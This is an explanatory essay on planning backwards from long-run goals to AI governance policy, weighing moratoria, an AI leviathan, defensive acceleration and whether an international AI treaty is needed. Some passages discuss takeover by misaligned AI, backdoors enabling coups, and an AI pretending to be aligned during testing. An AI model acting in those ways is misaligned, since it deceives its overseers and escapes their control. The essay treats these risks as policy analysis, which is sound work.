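# Working backwards from long-run goals to AI policy, and what the method says about international AI treaties

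## What back-chaining is and how it came into AI governance

Back-chaining means planning backwards from a goal. The planner picks a state of the world they want to reach, asks what would have to be true just before it, and repeats the question for each earlier condition until they reach something a person or an organisation can do now. A forward planner starts from present means and opportunities and asks what good they could lead to. Most people do a bit of both.

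The literature review *Advanced AI governance* describes AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Many researchers in the field care most about a distant outcome, a world that gets through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe, but have little to guide their choice of what to do this year. They usually choose by back-chaining, which means working backwards from the outcome they want to what they should do now. One step towards that outcome may be an agreement between the United States, China and other countries to limit dangerous AI development. No such agreement is in force, and people disagree about whether one is possible, necessary or a good idea.

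### Cutting a defence budget

In his March 2010 blog post *Theory of Change*, the American programmer and political activist Aaron Swartz used the example of cutting US defence spending to distinguish two ways of thinking. People with what he called a "theory of action" start with what they already know how to do and apply it to the defence budget. A blogger writes a post and shares it on Facebook, a professional writer writes a book, and an academic publishes papers.

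A "theory of change" starts from the smaller budget and repeatedly asks what concrete step would bring it about. The budget shrinks if Congress authorises less money for next year, which takes a majority in the House and the Senate and the president's signature. Swartz suggested that politicians are moved to vote for a cut by their own sense of what is right, their wish for re-election, and pressure from their peers. For the first of these motives, the planner next asks who could convince a politician that a cut serves what she already believes. A stranger who stops Nancy Pelosi in a hallway can't, because she has no reason to trust him, but someone she trusts might. The planner then has to find out whom the politicians trust and what would persuade those people. Somebody also has to draft a measure, get it introduced, and hold the votes together when the text comes up.

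The two plans hardly overlap. Working forwards produces a post for whoever reads the blog, while working backwards produces a list of legislators and the people they listen to or, on the re-election branch, an organised group of voters in particular districts. The backward plan may still include a blog post, but only if it reaches one of those people. Swartz allowed that the exercise might not be worth the trouble for a single post. He was complaining about Washington organisations that spend millions of dollars a year and have hardly begun to think this way. In a companion post, *A Theory of Change*, he described the usual fault: campaign groups have a couple of steps at the beginning (write to your congressman) and a couple at the end (carbon emissions stop), and seem to expect a miracle in between.

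Some conditions in such a chain must all be met, while others are alternatives. The cut needs the House, the Senate and the president, so it fails if any of them rejects it. But conviction, re-election or peer pressure might each be enough to win a given vote. The "chain" is therefore a tree, and a planner who writes down a single branch has dropped the others without giving a reason. Seth Finkelstein, commenting under Swartz's post, pointed out that a planner may also work all the way back and find that nobody knows how to do what is required, or that trying it is very risky.

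### The procedure for an AI agreement

Applied to AI and to the agreement above, back-chaining has seven steps.

1. **Choose the outcome and describe it.** This is the end state (some authors call it the endgame). A theory of victory is a description of a successful outcome together with a plausible account of how the world reaches it.
2. **Decide whether the outcome requires an international agreement.** National laws, company policies or technical progress might get there without one.
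3. **Specify the agreement.** An effective agreement is one that the states that matter join, that changes what they do, and whose observance others can check.
4. **Work back to its conditions.** The technical ones concern verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps to the agreement. The political ones concern what would bring governments to sign.
5. **Estimate the odds.** The conditions have to come about before the point of no return, the time after which an agreement could no longer meaningfully reduce the risk.
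6. **Choose present-day actions.** Between the agreement and today's work lie intermediate goals, aims more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a particular project. A robust action is one worth taking under several different end states or forecasts.
7. **Check progress.** Planners compare the chain with what governments and companies actually do, and change it where it has gone wrong.

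In practice, planners move back and forth between these steps. If the odds at step 5 are bad, they may return to step 3 and try a weaker agreement, or choose a different outcome.

All seven steps use a few technical and legal terms. Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The strictest proposals are meant to prevent or delay it, and they usually target computing power. A company makes a modern AI model by training it, which means running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

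If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform 10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations in total, about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A real run on the same hardware would perform fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the training run or a ban on it.

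AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations in parallel. Developers run thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity. In principle, inspectors can count chips and meter power, but they have no similar way to track new ideas. This is the main reason compute is an appealing basis for an agreement. However, compute is only an indirect measure of an AI system's ability, since a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations. *Advanced AI governance* also describes an ongoing dispute over whether present methods, given enough computing power and data, will lead to the most advanced AI.

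A treaty is a formally binding agreement between states. "Agreement" covers both treaties and less formal deals, such as a joint declaration, matching promises by two leaders, or an understanding between regulators. A government that breaks a treaty breaks international law, while the main consequences of dropping an informal promise are damage to its reputation and the other side's response. Informal deals are quicker to make and easier to leave. Legal form does not determine whether an agreement is effective in the sense of step 3, since states can sign a treaty without anyone being able to check that they comply.

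### Energy studies and programme evaluation

The method is decades older than its use for AI. In 1967 the futures researcher Erich Jantsch distinguished exploratory forecasting, which means predicting where things are heading, from normative forecasting, which means setting a goal for technology and working out what would achieve it, as in the Apollo programme. Energy analysts took up the normative kind in the 1970s. *Integrated Backcasting* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy) traces the first such studies to the aftermath of the oil shocks. According to Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), standard energy forecasts of the period extended past trends and predicted that consumption would climb fast and that large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants would have to meet it. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins instead started from a society with low demand and renewable supply and worked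 backwards to find the policies that would lead there.

John Robinson, a researcher in Canada, named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He used the word to mean setting policy goals and then determining how to meet them. Futures studies now use it for any method that first describes a desirable future and then works out paths to it. Robinson turned Lovins's principles into six steps. In the central step, the analyst modeled the whole economy in the final year and derived the matching demand for energy. This is stricter than most later uses of backcasting. Someone who has to write down the future economy in numbers finds out early if the parts don't fit together. Quist reports that Robinson wanted to show how feasible various energy futures were relative to one another, and what each implied for society and the environment, rather than to produce blueprints.

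In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. He also noted that one can work back from an undesirable future to learn how to avoid it, as much thinking about AI catastrophe does. In a 1996 article that Quist summarises, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg wrote that backcasting suits complex, persistent problems that call for major change, where the dominant trend is part of the problem, markets fail to price the harm, and the time horizon is long enough for slow alternatives to mature.

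AI fits most of that description, at least as people who want an agreement see it. They fear the very trend that forecasters extend, and much of the harm would fall on people who neither build nor buy the systems. But the time horizon fits badly. An energy planner could allow 40 or 50 years for replacing power stations, while many advocates of an AI agreement think they have a few years, so even a sound path may be useless to them if it depends on slow institutional growth.

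From the early 1990s, Dutch, Swedish and Canadian researchers brought companies, officials and citizens into backcasting exercises, partly to win their commitment to the results. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) found 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 that use "backcasting" in the title, abstract or keywords, and warn that the term has no standard definition.

The term "theory of change" has a different origin. Swartz first heard it among nonprofit organisations, which had largely taken it from people who evaluate social programmes. In 1995 the American evaluation researcher Carol Weiss urged evaluators to write down the steps by which a programme was supposed to produce its results and to check each one, so that they could trace a failure to a particular step. One of Swartz's readers, who worked for a nonprofit, wrote that he used the idea this way, to find the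 point of failure. The term is broader than back-chaining. A comment on the forum post *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* gives the example of WikiLeaks, whose founders believed that a single mechanism, leaking, could influence governments, and had no multi-step plan.

### Strategic clarity and intermediate goals

Both traditions deal with goals that people can describe fairly well, but AI governance had trouble describing its goals. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, complained that the field lacked strategic clarity. People wanted the arrival of advanced AI to go well, but they could name few intermediate goals that would clearly make this more likely. Between 2020 and 2022, "intermediate goal" and "theory of victory" became common terms among AI governance researchers. Some used "theory of victory" only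 for the best few per cent of possible outcomes, while others used it for any outcome that counts as success, however likely.

By February 2023, *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) was describing back-chaining from goals to the actions of relevant actors as the standard approach. Stein-Perlman also repeated the complaint that not knowing what specifically would be good to do was keeping people from doing useful things. His example of a sharply defined intermediate goal is a treaty to prevent risky AI development, but he adds that many goals, such as gaining influence, should be matters of degree. When he thinks about theories of victory, he looks for the necessary and sufficient conditions for whatever makes a scenario a success and asks how to bring them about, which is a more formal version of Swartz's question. Tracing the idea further back is hard because AI governance researchers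 leave so much unpublished. Even the lengthy *Advanced AI governance* claims to capture at best about 70 per cent of the work.

### Two backcasting exercises on AI

Few groups have published a backcasting exercise on the general future of AI. In the summer of 2022, researchers in Hungary brought together a panel of people from business, universities and civil society whose work touched on AI. The panel met on two separate days. On the first day, participants worked in changing groups to write headlines from an ideal future. The researchers merged these into one vision, which the participants reviewed and revised. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked backwards through the steps needed in 2050, 2040 and 2025. Afterwards, the researchers mapped how participants thought the factors involved influenced one another.

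Individual well-being was at the centre of the map, with ten factors feeding directly into it. The participants thought that AI could serve well-being only under certain preconditions: people keep oversight of how AI develops, knowledge of how it works is open to all, the public takes part in decisions, and society respects ecological limits. Most also thought that the profit motive would have to weaken. These are very general conditions for a good world, and each would need its own long chain of steps before anyone could act on it. All the participants were white and all but one were men. All were also European, yet nobody mentioned the EU's regulation of AI at any point. That is odd for an exercise meant to end in policy, and it suggests that people can describe a good future with little thought for the institutions that would have to bring it about.

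The other exercise included more people with experience of government. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held it in Washington on 12 June 2024, and the institute's staff supplied the historical material. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive-branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with the organisers.

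The organisers gave the participants two scenarios set in 2045. In *Rising Choir*, an AI tool gathers public opinion and makes direct democracy possible at every level, while robots, two for each person, do nearly all daily tasks. In *The Singularis*, AI-enhanced and unenhanced humans live together in harmony. Two groups, one for each scenario, had an hour to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how the world had got there. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if on a book tour. Over lunch the participants heard three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on technologies that displaced workers, on investment booms and busts, and on monopolies. In the afternoon they revised their paths to 2045.

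The groups spent much of the morning disputing the scenarios. After the history, they talked more broadly about institutions, regulation and investment. The day ended with two policy themes. The first was governance that balances innovation against the public good, with new approaches to monopoly. The second was multilateral cooperation on rules, which participants valued as a way to keep regulation from fragmenting and to spread the benefits of AI. Limits on dangerous development were not part of this theme, because the organisers had deliberately set aside doomsday scenarios and existential risk.

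The *Rising Choir* text given to participants stipulates that AI in 2045 has not become artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), because regulation and limits on development have held it back. Someone interested in an AI agreement would work back from that stipulation, asking who imposed the limits and how they got China and the United States to accept them. In the discussions that Lempert and colleagues report, the group instead talked about the opinion tool, productivity, shrinking populations and distrust of institutions.

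Nobody seems to have measured whether backcasting leads to better decisions, so for now the case for it rests on argument and on the reports of people who use it. Lempert and colleagues had the impression that the case studies widened the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate even that. They suggest surveys before and after, and a comparison of workshops with and without the historical material. In the older literature, Quist found that earlier evaluations had looked at learning and results soon after an exercise, or at most three years on, and that little was known about longer-term impact. He went back to three Dutch exercises, on protein foods, household nutrition and rural land use, to ask what determines whether anything comes of them after five to ten years. This is useful to know, but people can act on a bad idea for a decade, so follow-up doesn't show that the decisions were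 good. A proper test would compare the choices of similar groups who had planned in different ways.

### The case for planning forwards

The main argument against long backward chains is that in an unpredictable field they amount to wishful thinking. Suppose a plan needs seven things to happen in a row, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened. Although each step is likely, the whole plan has only about a 21 per cent chance of success (0.8^7). A second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one works to about 38 per cent, but routes to an AI agreement are seldom independent, because most need the US and Chinese governments to want roughly the same thing at roughly the same time.

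Chess players start by gaining pieces, space and safety for the king, and plan a particular checkmate only once it comes into view. The same approach in policy means building general advantage (expertise, money, trusted contacts in government) and waiting to see which opportunities appear.

The Japanese navy's planning before the Second World War turned out worse. Its strategists expected one decisive fleet battle to settle a war with the United States, as Tsushima had settled the war with Russia in 1905, and they worked backwards from that battle to decide what types of ship to build. They neglected attacks on American shipping and protected their own poorly. The Americans had held similar ideas, but after losing much of their battle fleet at Pearl Harbor they had to turn to taking islands one after another, which worked far better.

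The example is weaker than it looks, because American industry could outbuild Japan's under almost any strategy, and a decisive battle may really have been Japan's only chance. The planners' clearest mistake was to work from only one ending. If they had listed all the ways Japan could lose, they would have included the loss of its merchant shipping, and that would have been back-chaining too. Seeking general advantage can also mislead planners. North Vietnam's Tet Offensive of 1968 was a military defeat, but it helped win the war by demoralising the American public. A planner who counted only troops and territory would have advised against it. Nobody has much experience of what counts as an advantage in a new field like AI, so intuitions about it deserve less trust there than in chess.

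The better answer to the objection is to work from both ends, as some computer search algorithms do. Suppose a program is looking for a ten-step route with three choices at each step. Searching only from the start, it may have to examine 3^10, or 59,049, sequences. If it searches five steps forward from the start and five steps back from the goal until the two searches meet, it examines about 2 × 3^5, or 486. Policy options can't be laid out this neatly, and the saving depends on recognising where the two searches meet. Still, a planner who knows both what an agreement would need and what governments can readily do has far fewer possibilities to consider in between.

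Stein-Perlman recommends something close to this. Alongside back-chaining, he recommends looking for affordances, which are actions that an actor could take and would be glad to take but would not think of unaided. He lists what states and AI companies can do: regulate, fund research, share information, negotiate and make treaties. When an actor has unusual abilities and listens to advice, he thinks it can be better to start from those abilities than from what would be ideal. In futures studies, the Swedish researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson also treat forecasting and backcasting as complements, according to Quist. They first compare the forecast with the goal, and work backwards only if present trends look unlikely to reach it. The futurist Andy Hines's project worked backwards first, from 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035. It then forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 and compared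 the results for plausibility.

Planning from both ends gives less protection against attachment to the goal itself. People want a smaller defence budget because they want fewer wars, or money for something else, but an organisation built to cut the budget may keep at it long after a better way to achieve those ends has appeared. An AI treaty is also a means to other ends. People who have spent years on one branch will be slow to leave it, so they have reason to write down at the start, while they are still considering the other branches, what evidence would make them switch.

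## Choosing and describing the outcome to work back from

"Advanced AI goes well" is too vague an outcome to work back from, because people could defend almost any policy as a step towards it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios and strategy, proposes a narrower outcome it calls existential security. In this state, there is negligible risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. The risk must stay negligible indefinitely, or at least long enough for people to plan carefully what they want from AI.

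The group thinks such a goal is easier to plan for than a list of disasters to avoid, just as a chess beginner can learn one sound arrangement of the pieces more easily than the right reply to every opening trap. A measure against one disaster may also make another more likely. For instance, moving all advanced AI into a single guarded government laboratory might keep it from terrorists, but it would give whoever ran the laboratory a great deal of power.

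### Five criteria

Convergence Analysis gives five criteria for a usable theory of victory. The first is that the risk stays negligible for a very long time, with failure expected only after several hundred or several thousand years. Nuclear deterrence doesn't meet this standard. Under mutually assured destruction, each side holds back because it would be destroyed in return, which works only as long as leaders behave more or less rationally. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years (0.99^80).

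People manage most risks, such as floods and recessions, without ever bringing them close to zero, and societies recover when they happen. Societies would not recover from extinction, so even a small yearly risk of it becomes unacceptable if it never falls. As Convergence Analysis points out, a yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99^100). If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total would still be alarming, but it would never exceed about 18 per cent.

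An end state should also leave later choices open. A world government that used AI to watch everyone and that nobody could remove might keep the risk from AI near zero for a thousand years, but it would still be a terrible outcome to plan for. The same criterion counts against locking in a mediocre future. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that even if AI poses no existential risk, the first future available isn't necessarily the best one.

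The route has to be plausible. Much of the danger would go away if all the major AI companies voluntarily stopped developing advanced AI tomorrow, but this is unlikely because each would have to trust its competitors not to carry on and take its customers. The route also has to include actions people can take. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI progress permanently, but that would be luck rather than something people could bring about. Hobbhahn and colleagues compiled six ways the transition could go well, including one in which alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have) turns out to be much easier than expected. Convergence Analysis calls that scenario more of a hope than a plan.

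Finally, a theory of victory should hold across scenarios, which are combinations of answers to open questions such as when advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is. In one well-known plan, a single company builds a minimal aligned AI as capable as a person and uses it to end the period of danger. If alignment is too hard for that company to solve in time, the plan causes the disaster it was meant to prevent.

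Almost no single plan passes this last test, and nobody could run it in full. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 open questions with 47 possible answers in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Convergence Analysis therefore suggests a set of conditional plans, each specifying which end state to pursue in a given scenario and by what route. A planner can always meet the criterion on paper by adding another condition, but it is harder to find out which scenario one is in while there is still time to change course.

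### A moratorium, a leviathan or better defences

Convergence Analysis examines three candidates without choosing between them. The first is an international moratorium, in which states agree to stop AI development beyond a certain threshold, or of particular kinds. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI below such a threshold, and can build stronger systems later if it judges them safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a harsher version in *Time* magazine. He would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the training compute anyone may use, including militaries, and lower the cap as training methods improve. He would also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

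Others would build up to a halt, or make it temporary. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes countries first developing the ability to monitor and restrict AI (an "off switch"), which they may later use for a moratorium. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, imagines governments and leading companies agreeing to a temporary moratorium after a series of near misses. Meanwhile, they spend heavily on safety research and set up international verification to detect violations.

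How long a restriction on AI lasts affects how much hardware it has to cover. Training methods keep improving, so a model that needs a data centre today may eventually need only a laptop. A pause of ten or twenty years could perhaps work by supervising only data centres, but a permanent ban might have to cover personal computers too, unless training methods stop improving first.

A moratorium keeps the risk low and leaves choices open while it holds, but it is not very plausible. Any state able to build advanced AI has a strong reason to do so before its rivals, and even without rivals it would want the medical advances and economic growth. Stopping all of these states would take more coordination than the world has ever managed.

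The second candidate is an AI leviathan, a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with advanced AI, that enforces safety on everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a version that enforces treaties between rival states and is too powerful for any of them to defy. Several powers might set up such an enforcer together, or the first to develop advanced AI might impose it. MIRI's "US National Project", in which the United States races to build superintelligence and then controls AI development worldwide, belongs to the second kind. According to MIRI, the project would have to:

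- stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid losing control of its own systems
- turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else
- avoid an authoritarian power grab at home.

The plan fails if any one of these fails. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's longer report, suggests that a project might be much safer if it aimed at one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence.

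Even a leviathan that worked could be dangerous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", because whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority. An engineer or hacker who planted a backdoor in the system might be able to do the same. The economist Samuel Hammond favours a "bounded leviathan" that stays under human control. But making a leviathan easier for people to restrain also makes it easier for malicious or foolish people to stop it from enforcing anything.

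Convergence Analysis argues that a leviathan isn't worth building if the first transformative AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. (Transformative AI roughly means AI capable enough to replace people in most work.) This rule compares the wrong probabilities. Suppose the system has a 30 per cent chance of bad goals and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success. Under the rule, people shouldn't build the leviathan, although it might work up to 70 per cent of the time. The rule should instead compare the chance that the leviathan works with the chance that the moratorium works, adjusted for how bad each failure would be. That adjustment favours the moratorium, since people can try again after a failed negotiation but may not be able to after building a leviathan with bad goals.

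The third candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that mainly protect people, such as AI for cybersecurity, biosecurity and safety research, and delay those that mainly help attackers. In the end state, defensive technology stays permanently ahead of offensive technology. No technology is off limits forever, though some have to wait until the defences are ready. Governments could fund defensive research, pay companies to do it, and ban some offensive technologies outright.

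Without intervention, companies develop what sells, which isn't necessarily what protects people. It's often hard to predict whether a technology will favour attack or defence. A whole society has to adopt a defence before it works, while an attacker may need only one working weapon. If the plan also requires rival states to slow down offensive AI, it faces the same difficulty as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis thinks the plan may work better as an addition to another plan than by itself.

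The first two candidates closely resemble early proposals for dealing with nuclear weapons. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to coordinate before an arms race began. He interested Roosevelt in the idea, but Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written shortly after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested that the Americans could use their temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary. Einstein rejected preventive war, since beating the Soviet Union would take a ground invasion and leave Western Europe in ruins, and called for a world government instead.

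The third candidate has no close nuclear equivalent, because a nuclear weapon can deter another but can't stop one already on its way. A moratorium on AI would be easier than one on nuclear weapons in one respect, because a government that might lose control of its own AI system has a selfish reason not to build it, which was never true of the bomb. But it would be harder in others, because AI has many peaceful uses and a thief can copy a trained model.

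### Nine strategic visions

The three candidates leave out many possible outcomes. MIRI also describes a trajectory in which governments regulate AI companies only lightly, and another in which countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Räuker and Aird, in a survey of AI governance researchers, include a future in which humanity "muddles through" with many different measures and competent institutions.

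A fuller set comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) describes nine visions of how the world could get safely through the transition to powerful AI. The visions differ in how much and in what way governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how countries relate to one another over it.

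The researchers rate each vision red, yellow or green on its feasibility and on how it would affect three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They describe the ratings as subjective. Rating the risks separately is better than asking whether overall risk is negligible, because a single score would hide tradeoffs. A national project, for example, might reduce the danger from careless private developers but make war or a coup more likely. Even so, planners who agree on every rating may choose different visions if one fears war most and another fears an AI takeover most.

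Delaney and colleagues also look for the empirical questions that divide supporters of different visions. One is how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow, governments have time to build new institutions, but if it is fast, they have to rely on existing ones. Another is how much AI will change the balance between countries. If a small lead in AI brings lasting dominance, a country has strong reason not to let a rival get ahead. If AI spreads through the economy more like electricity did, several powers could live with each other's progress. In the researchers' scheme, the answers guide the choice of vision, which then guides policy. For example, someone who wants to preserve a balance of power would see less value in a bigger American lead over China.

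### How timelines and alignment change the choice

A comparison of three strategies makes the role of such beliefs easier to see.

- **Cooperative development** uses national and international rules to help trustworthy developers stay ahead. They build aligned AI and spread it widely as protection against misused or misaligned systems. Defensive acceleration is one form of it.
- **Strategic advantage** means that the United States, or a group of allies, takes over its AI companies in law or in practice, speeds up their work and establishes a dominant position.
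- **Global moratorium** slows or pauses the most advanced AI through international control of large training runs.

The table shows the favoured strategy for different timelines if all three are possible and the planner starts out indifferent between them. A timeline here is the number of years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

| Time left | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
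|---|---|---|---|
| About three years or less | Strategic advantage, or possibly a moratorium | Probably a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Up to five years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Five to twenty years | Cooperative development | A demanding form of cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| More than twenty years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

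If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins a race, because nobody can control the result. If it is easy and time is short, the main dangers are misuse and conflict, which a dominant power might contain sooner than cooperation could. With only a year or two left, however, a pause may be worthwhile even if alignment is easy, just to give societies time to prepare. With more than twenty years, researchers could make progress on alignment while people benefited from weaker systems.

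The middle column is the hardest to plan for. At moderate difficulty, an AI system may pretend to be aligned during testing, so a dangerous one could get through ordinary product regulation.

Some strategies are also easier to leave than others. A government that starts with cooperative development can tighten the rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium, or switch to a race. A government that starts with a race damages the trust it would need for either alternative. Leaving a moratorium is risky if chip production has continued during it, since developers could suddenly run years of new ideas on much faster hardware. These differences are a good reason to treat cooperative development as the default when the evidence is unclear.

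A planner who looks up only the most likely cell in the table can choose the wrong policy. Suppose a race does no harm if alignment is easy and 100 units of harm if it is hard, while a moratorium does 5 units of harm through delay either way. The moratorium then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of hard alignment exceeds 5 per cent, so someone who is 90 per cent sure that alignment is easy should still prefer it. These figures are invented, but delay is usually much less harmful than extinction.

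This argument assumes that governments can secure a moratorium, which is probably the least feasible of the three strategies. Cooperative development is probably the most feasible. If an attempt at a moratorium had a one in ten chance of success, and failure left a less careful country in the lead in AI development, the threshold would be well above 5 per cent. It would also rise if a moratorium might permanently block beneficial AI.

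### A holding position or a final future

Existential security is an interim goal that requires only that people stay alive and able to choose. They can act on it without first agreeing on what the good life is. It is also far easier to work backwards from "no one trains a model above this threshold without inspection" than from the Hungarian panel's ideal 2060. Convergence Analysis hopes that a secure position would allow a "long reflection", in which humanity decides without hurry what its long-term relationship with AI should be.

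People who want to aim at a final future reply that no holding position is neutral or without drawbacks. Whoever controls the chips while AI is paused will have a large say in what comes next. During a pause, patients also go without treatments that AI might have found, and the world lacks its help against pandemics and nuclear war, so the plan that most reduces the risk from AI may not be the safest overall. Political support can also fade if the public hears only about what it must give up.

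These are good reasons to describe the way out of a holding position, but not to design a whole future in advance. A plan for a moratorium should say what evidence would justify lifting it, who would decide, and what happens to the accumulated hardware. Convergence Analysis allows for a similar sequence, in which planners first pursue an achievable outcome that gains time and later pursue a lasting one.

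### Whose values define success

Another argument for a minimal goal is that it appeals to people with different moral and political views. Most people want humanity to survive and to be able to correct its mistakes. A Chinese official and an American senator can both object to an AI system that nobody controls, even if they agree on little else.

Fewer people agree on the goal as it becomes more specific. One set of criteria for comparing the three strategies puts avoiding extinction first, then requires that the future be no worse than current Western liberal democracies. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept that benchmark in a joint plan. Even the goal of keeping options open favours people who are unsure about the ideal society over those who think they already know it. Some people also reject human survival as a requirement. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent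 machines as our "mind children" and held that humans should step aside when they can no longer contribute. Someone with that view could count a future without people as a success.

Planners don't need to resolve all this for an agreement between states, because governments often sign the same text for different reasons. A leviathan makes the problem much harder, because its builders have to decide what it will enforce, for whom, and who may change its instructions, perhaps with no later chance to reconsider. Convergence Analysis raises these questions but doesn't answer them. Countries with no advanced AI industry have the most reason to press for answers, since they would live under the system without having built it.

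### Whether planners need a shared target

Convergence Analysis encourages everyone working on AI governance to state their preferred theory of victory, and to do so publicly where appropriate. Otherwise they may undermine each other's work without noticing. For example, one group might lobby for the United States to outpace China while another tries to persuade Chinese officials that the United States isn't seeking an advantage.

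Against this, *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that visions of the future can enter policy and leave less room for alternatives. It recommends basing regulation on pragmatism rather than "speculative dogmatism". *Radical Optionality* takes a related position, arguing that if nobody knows how transformative AI will arrive or how best to govern it, governments should keep their options open. For example, CFG, a European think tank, chose twenty policy options for Europe because each performs well in all five of its scenarios about the future of AI.

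Keeping options open works while the options are compatible. Convergence Analysis prefers measures that support several theories of victory, such as raising public awareness of the risk, and would commit to one theory or a few compatible ones only if such measures are scarce. But some decisions close off alternatives even if nobody has chosen an end state. A government that races for dominance can't also reassure the rival whose signature it needs on a treaty. So researchers can divide their efforts among several end states, but a government facing such a decision has to know which ones it is giving up. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND's Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised arguments of this kind into work on concrete strategies, which doesn't require everyone to share one end state.

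The end states differ widely in how much diplomacy they require. In the table below, "none" means that rival powers don't need to agree on anything, "limited" means common rules on a few practices, and "extensive" means that every state able to build advanced AI accepts binding restrictions and checks.

| End state | Agreement needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, with companies mostly free to act | None | Each country makes its own rules |
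| One country dominates AI and enforces safety | None | It compels rivals instead of persuading them, though it may need allies |
| Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage | None or limited | The threat can work without a deal, but shared red lines would make a mistaken attack less likely |
| Defensive technology stays ahead of offensive | None or limited | Countries can fund defences alone, but delaying offensive AI takes cooperation, and more of it the longer the delay |
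| Cooperative development by several trusted developers | Limited | Developers need common rules on testing and transparency to avoid undercutting one another |
| Temporary moratorium | Extensive | All leading developers must stop together, although supervising data centres may be enough |
| Indefinite moratorium | Extensive | The restrictions must last and may have to reach much smaller computers |
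| Jointly created AI leviathan | Extensive | The founding powers must agree on who controls the enforcer and what it enforces |

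## Deciding whether the outcome requires an international agreement

If a planner's desired outcome seems to require an international agreement, the planner should check whether something easier would achieve the same outcome. An agreement to limit AI would be slow to negotiate and hard to maintain, and several well-argued plans don't rely on one.

### The argument for a treaty

The case for a treaty rests on three premises:

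1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would cross borders.
2. If one state holds back, others will build the dangerous system anyway.
3. Rival states can't rely on each other's promises unless they can check them.

If all three are true, preventing the catastrophe requires an agreement that covers every state able to build such a system and lets each check on the others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation for much the same reasons. It also gives a practical reason: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so even checking compliance requires cooperation.

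The claim that harm would cross borders is very plausible for an AI system that escapes human control or for an engineered pandemic. It is much less plausible for biased hiring software, which national law can deal with. Harm that crosses borders also does not necessarily require a treaty. Computer viruses cross borders, and countries mostly respond by defending their own networks.

Whether other countries will build the system anyway depends on how far behind they are. If none could catch up for twenty years, a national law would be enough for that long. Whether promises need checking depends on what a state would gain by breaking one.

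### How long a pause by one country would last

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

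The six-month figure is based on comparisons of AI models from 2025, and the gap may have changed a lot since, so a planner in late 2026 needs a current measurement. Even that could mislead, because companies often have more capable systems internally than they have released. Followers also learn from the leader's products and publications, so they might slow down if the leader stopped. And the estimate covers only the time a Chinese company would need to reach the American frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

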